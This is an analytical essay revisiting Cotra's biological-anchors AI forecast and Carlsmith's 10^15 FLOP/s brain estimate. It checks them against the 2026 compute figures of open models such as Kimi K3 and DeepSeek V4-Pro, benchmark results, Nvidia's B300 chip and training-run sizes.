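Nobody can settle the forecast before 2043, and its definition is strict enough that AI progress up to late 2026 doesn't refute it. But today's AI systems already do a lot of skilled work on far less than 10^20 FLOP/s, so the 16 per cent estimate looks too low.

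### Which inputs were wrong

AI hasn't yet made the world economy grow ten times as fast, so Cotra's median date of about 2050 remains untested. But in his 2026 review, Alexander compared some of her inputs with what happened, using a 2025 report card by John Crox on Davidson's version of the model. Crox took his numbers from Epoch AI.

The biggest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200 per cent. At Epoch AI's rate, the computation needed for a given result halves every seven or eight months instead of every two or three years.

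Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the falling price of computation but left out the growing length of training runs. With that included, the computation in the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year. Multiplying by the threefold gain from algorithms gives 10.7-fold annual growth in "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it.

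He says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Over five years, that would multiply it by about 600, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would multiply it by about 140,000, more than 200 times as much.

Alexander's figure of 3.6 may overstate the annual growth Cotra expected, at least after 2025. Her central rates for those years are 1.32-fold a year for algorithms, 1.32 for hardware prices and 1.41 for spending, which multiply to only about 2.5. By Alexander's numbers, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. If she expected 2.5-fold growth, they account for a little over half, and her assumptions about physical computation were also well off.

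These are all growth rates. The error in Cotra's starting price for 2020, which she corrected in 2022, came on top of them.

### Why algorithmic progress was so far off

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the best of the six models they tested needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

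She assumed slower progress than the study found because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image classification, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. This adjustment made her estimate less accurate, but the estimate would have been far too low even without it, because halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

Alexander explains that later research found measured progress could differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, but more remained to be discovered at the frontier.

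Yudkowsky had attacked this input in 2021. He argued that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress implied that somebody could have matched AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, using 2006 methods and only 8 to 16 times as much computation, which he found absurd. If methods instead became three times as efficient each year, the difference over ten years would be about 59,000-fold. Even that may be too low if the older methods couldn't have matched AlphaGo with any amount of computation.

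Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He criticised her for entering the rates of improvement in hardware and algorithms as single numbers instead of ranges. Uncertainty about a growth rate compounds every year, so ranges would have given more probability to early dates.

Some readers of Alexander's review suspected that Cotra had started from a date that sounded respectable and fitted her assumptions to it. They thought that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep that date. Alexander came to doubt this because there was hardly any other research on algorithmic progress for her to choose from.

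The model did, however, make it easy to arrive at a date near the middle of the century. In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 essay on the report, Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, and assumed slower economic growth, slower hardware progress, and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of the changes offset each other.

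### Whether the brain figure was one of the errors

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander attributes the forecast's error to the growth rates and doesn't attribute it to the estimate of the brain's computing power.

The table shows roughly how faster growth changes the importance of that figure. It starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and uses the medium-horizon anchor. It ignores spending limits and assumes constant growth, so the years are only illustrative.

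| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Training FLOP | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^29 | 2031 | 2026 |
| 10^15 | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10^18 | 8 × 10^39 | 2050 | 2036 |

At the faster growth rate, a thousandfold error in the brain figure moves the forecast date by about five years, and a tenfold error moves it by less than two. On Cotra's original assumptions, a tenfold error moved it by five to seven years. The error in the growth rate therefore distorted the forecast more than any plausible error in the brain figure would have.

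The forecast's record doesn't show that 10^15 is right. The forecast uses the brain figure only after Cotra multiplies it by ten to get the computation a transformative model would need. A brain figure of 10^14 with a hundredfold adjustment would give the same dates, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't show which brain figure is right.

*Open Thread 422*, also on Alexander's blog, quotes a comment by David Schneider-Joseph that objects to that adjustment because of how Cotra judged the AI designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. Many of her comparisons set other kinds of technology against their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines against kidneys. He argues that these have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

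But the answer should depend heavily on the year. Even at Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, the computation needed falls about 250-fold in 20 years. If her comparisons can't distinguish 2000 from 2020 or 2040, the adjustment could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. An error that size would affect the forecast as much as the same error in Carlsmith's number.

Alexander also thinks that recent AI has ruled out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet they aren't transformative. His evidence comes from METR, an organisation that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a person would need. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training, and a model can learn from feedback on short steps and then complete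 a long task. Success at hour-long tasks is therefore no evidence against the short-horizon anchor, and may support it if the models learned mostly from short steps.

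## Comparing the figure with the computation AI systems use

Carlsmith had to base his estimate on the brain because in 2020 no machine could do most of what people can do. AI systems now do a lot of skilled work, and anyone can calculate how much computation some of them use. If a system does a task as well as people on fewer than 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^15 is enough for that task. A system that fails or uses more doesn't refute Carlsmith's estimate, because better software might still do the task with 10^15 FLOP/s.

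### The FLOP/s of one model

The check needs a model whose size is public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes one that the Chinese company released in July 2026 for anyone to download. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its many sub-networks for each token (a word or part of a word). Each token passes through 16 of the 896 main sub-networks, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Each active parameter takes about two FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition.

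The chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured how fast K3 runs on a chip made by AMD. One of the settings in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* gives each user 50 tokens a second. A single stream of text at that speed needs:

2 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s

That is a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure. V4-Pro, the larger of two open models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 49 billion active parameters and would need about half as much computing power at the same speed. These operations are also less demanding than standard 32-bit FLOP. K3 stores its parameters in 4 bits and multiplies them by 8-bit numbers, and Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be precise enough for the brain's signals.

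The two-FLOP rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Based on the settings listed in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, V4-Pro needs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token with a million earlier tokens, three times what the rule gives. DeepSeek designed V4-Pro to reduce the computation used for attention, and its previous model needed almost four times as much FLOP per token as V4-Pro.

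Long reasoning adds to the total FLOP but not to the FLOP/s. A model or a person thinking for an hour uses 60 times as much computation as when thinking for a minute. Running many copies at once raises the rate. A hundred streams of K3 use 10^15 FLOP/s, which matches Carlsmith's figure, and a thousand use ten times that, though a thousand agents may be doing the work of more than one person.

The strongest closed models are harder to check because their developers don't publish active parameter counts. The rule may also underestimate the computation some of them use. The newsletter Latent Space describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", meaning it sends each token through some of its layers more than once. Still, at 50 tokens a second, a model would need ten trillion active parameters, about 100 times as many as K3, to reach 10^15 FLOP/s. Even a model with several times K3's active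 parameters that sent each token through all its layers twice would stay well below 10^15 FLOP/s.

### The three example tasks

Carlsmith's third example of what a brain can do, besides the software problem and the *Nature* review, is to read new problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and write answers that would get a perfect score, all within six hours. Each task has a time limit, so 10^15 FLOP/s allows a fixed amount of computation for it. The last column shows how many tokens K3 could process with that amount, not counting the computation used for attention.

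| Task | Time limit | FLOP allowed | Tokens for K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex software problem | 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^18 | 17 million |
| Putnam problems | 6 hours | 2 × 10^19 | 100 million |
| Review of a *Nature* paper | 1 week | 6 × 10^20 | 3 billion |

These allowances are generous. One stream writes only 180,000 tokens in an hour. *Kimi K3*, a page by the independent AI model tester Artificial Analysis, reports that K3 wrote 32 million tokens to complete the tester's full set of tests on the low-effort setting. Writing that many tokens would take about two hours at 10^15 FLOP/s, not counting the time to process the text K3 had to read.

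Software is the task with the most evidence. V4-Pro fixed 80.6 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real projects and count as solved only if the new code passes the project's own tests. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a newer test, close to the scores of two leading closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 (70) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73). K3 scored only 42 on the harder SWE-Marathon, though both closed models scored lower. So 10^15 FLOP/s looks like far more than enough for a large share of the software problems that a person could solve in an hour, but it isn't yet clear whether it is enough for all of them.

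V4-Pro scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, according to *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial summary of the model's results. It was part of a system that combines ordinary mathematical reasoning with formal proofs, which a computer can check. Six hours at 10^15 FLOP/s would allow V4-Pro about 220 million tokens, or 18 million for each of the 12 problems. The system may have used more than that, since it may have made a great many attempts. But there is now little doubt that machines can do mathematics at this level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems are far more difficult than the Putnam's.

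The *Nature* review is the hardest of the three tasks to judge, because there is no set of correct answers to check a review against. Carlsmith joked in a note that it was debatable whether GPT-3 could already do it, depending on one's opinion of peer review. K3 got 93.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 23.4 per cent on CritPt, a test of physics reasoning. Neither test measures whether a model can find the flaw in an experiment that nobody has reviewed before. If a model of K3's size can write a good enough review at all, computing power won't be the limit, since in a week the model could read a 20,000-token paper more than 100,000 times.

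### What the models still can't do

Carlsmith's claim covers every cognitive task, so AI systems' success at code and mathematics confirms only part of it. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the institute's standard for an employee, even though Fable and Astra ranked highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

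AI systems are also weak at using computers, although they are improving quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

Physical skills are a bigger gap in the evidence. For a task that needs a body, Carlsmith counts only the brain's part, so the claim covers controlling a robot hand but doesn't depend on anyone building a good one. K3 takes in text and images and produces text, so its scores don't show how much computation it takes to tie a shoelace or catch a ball. Speed also matters more for physical tasks. On its highest setting, K3 takes about 74 seconds to begin its answer, which is fine for a mathematics problem but too slow for catching a ball.

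A new employee learns on the job over months, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and what it learns during a task lasts only as long as the text it can look back on. Models have become good at learning within a single task, however. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts the player in unfamiliar settings and leaves it to work out what to do. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

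Adjusting a model's parameters takes roughly twice as much computation as running it. If K3 learned from every token it processed, one stream would need about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s instead of 10^13. Learning on the job therefore seems to fit within Carlsmith's figure, but no current method lets a model learn as much from a few months' experience as a person does.

The open models that fail use around 1 per cent of 10^15, so none of these failures is evidence that the figure is too low. The models may need to be bigger or to be trained differently, and their scores don't show which.

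### A current chip

Carlsmith compared his estimates with the V100 and with the Fugaku supercomputer. Nvidia's B300 is a good modern equivalent of the V100. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives the chip's speed in three number formats, and the speed depends heavily on which format a program uses.

| Machine | Number format | FLOP/s | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 10^14 | About $10,000 in 2020 |
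| Fugaku | 64-bit | 4 × 10^17 | About $1 billion |
| B300 | 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | Roughly $40,000 |
| B300 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | Roughly $40,000 |
| B300 | 4-bit | 1.35 × 10^16 | Roughly $40,000 |

The price is inferred from two Epoch AI figures. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the price of the GB300, a version of the B300 for large racks, at about 5.5 times that, adjusted for inflation.

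In 2020, reaching 10^15 FLOP/s took ten V100s, which cost about $100,000 in total. A single B300 now exceeds that rate in the same 16-bit format. About 180 B300s, costing roughly $7 million, match Fugaku's FLOP/s figure, but this comparison overstates the B300's relative performance because Fugaku's arithmetic is much more precise.

The 8-bit row is probably the fairest to compare with Carlsmith's figure, given his guess about the brain's precision. 8-bit precision was also still the more common choice at leading AI companies in late 2025, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think tank's analysis of export controls. SemiAnalysis puts the rental price of a B300 at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, so 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits costs 50 to 67 cents an hour. That much computing power draws about 420 watts, including a share of the cooling and other equipment, which is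 roughly 20 times what the brain uses.

But these are peak speeds, and memory usually limits the chips before arithmetic does. K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, and a B300 has 268 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least six chips. They have to read all the active parameters, 52 gigabytes, for each new token. At 50 tokens a second, one stream therefore uses about a third of one chip's memory bandwidth but only 0.2 per cent of its 8-bit arithmetic capacity. Companies make better use of the chips by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces tokens for several people.

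Storing a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would take about 370 to 3,700 B300s at one byte per synapse, and renting them would cost at least $800 an hour. Memory, which Carlsmith set aside, would account for nearly all of the cost of such a model. K3 avoids most of this cost because it is 70 to 700 times smaller.

### Training runs and a human lifetime

Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, the computation one brain performs by age 32. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 500 times as much. Larger runs have probably happened already, because companies often don't disclose these numbers and training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

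V4-Pro needed much less. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, and training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, including the 2 it takes to run the model:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 10^25 FLOP

So by Carlsmith's figure, V4-Pro's main training run used only about ten times as much computation as a person does in growing up.

The gap in data is far wider. Someone who read three or four words a second for 32 years without stopping would get through about 5 billion tokens. V4-Pro was trained on nearly 7,000 times as many. The two ratios differ because the brain, if Carlsmith is right, does about 700 times as much computation for each word it reads as V4-Pro does in training. So although people learn from much less text, they may not use much less computation to do it. That fits the suggestion by one of Cotra's readers that evolution made brains big to make up for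 a shortage of experience.

I wouldn't give this comparison much weight. People learn from sight, sound and touch as well as words, and they start with what evolution built into them. V4-Pro knows about more subjects than any one person, but people are still better at some ordinary work. The result also depends on the figure it is supposed to test. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, Grok 4 used only five lifetimes of computation, and if it does 10^18, Grok 4 used half of one.

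The size of a training run also does not indicate how much computation it takes to run a system that matches the brain. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, excluding attention, and would use the same amount if it had been trained on a tenth of the data or ten times as much. Extra training can reduce the computation needed for a given ability, because a small model that has trained for longer can sometimes match a bigger one. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level, while the largest training runs have kept growing.
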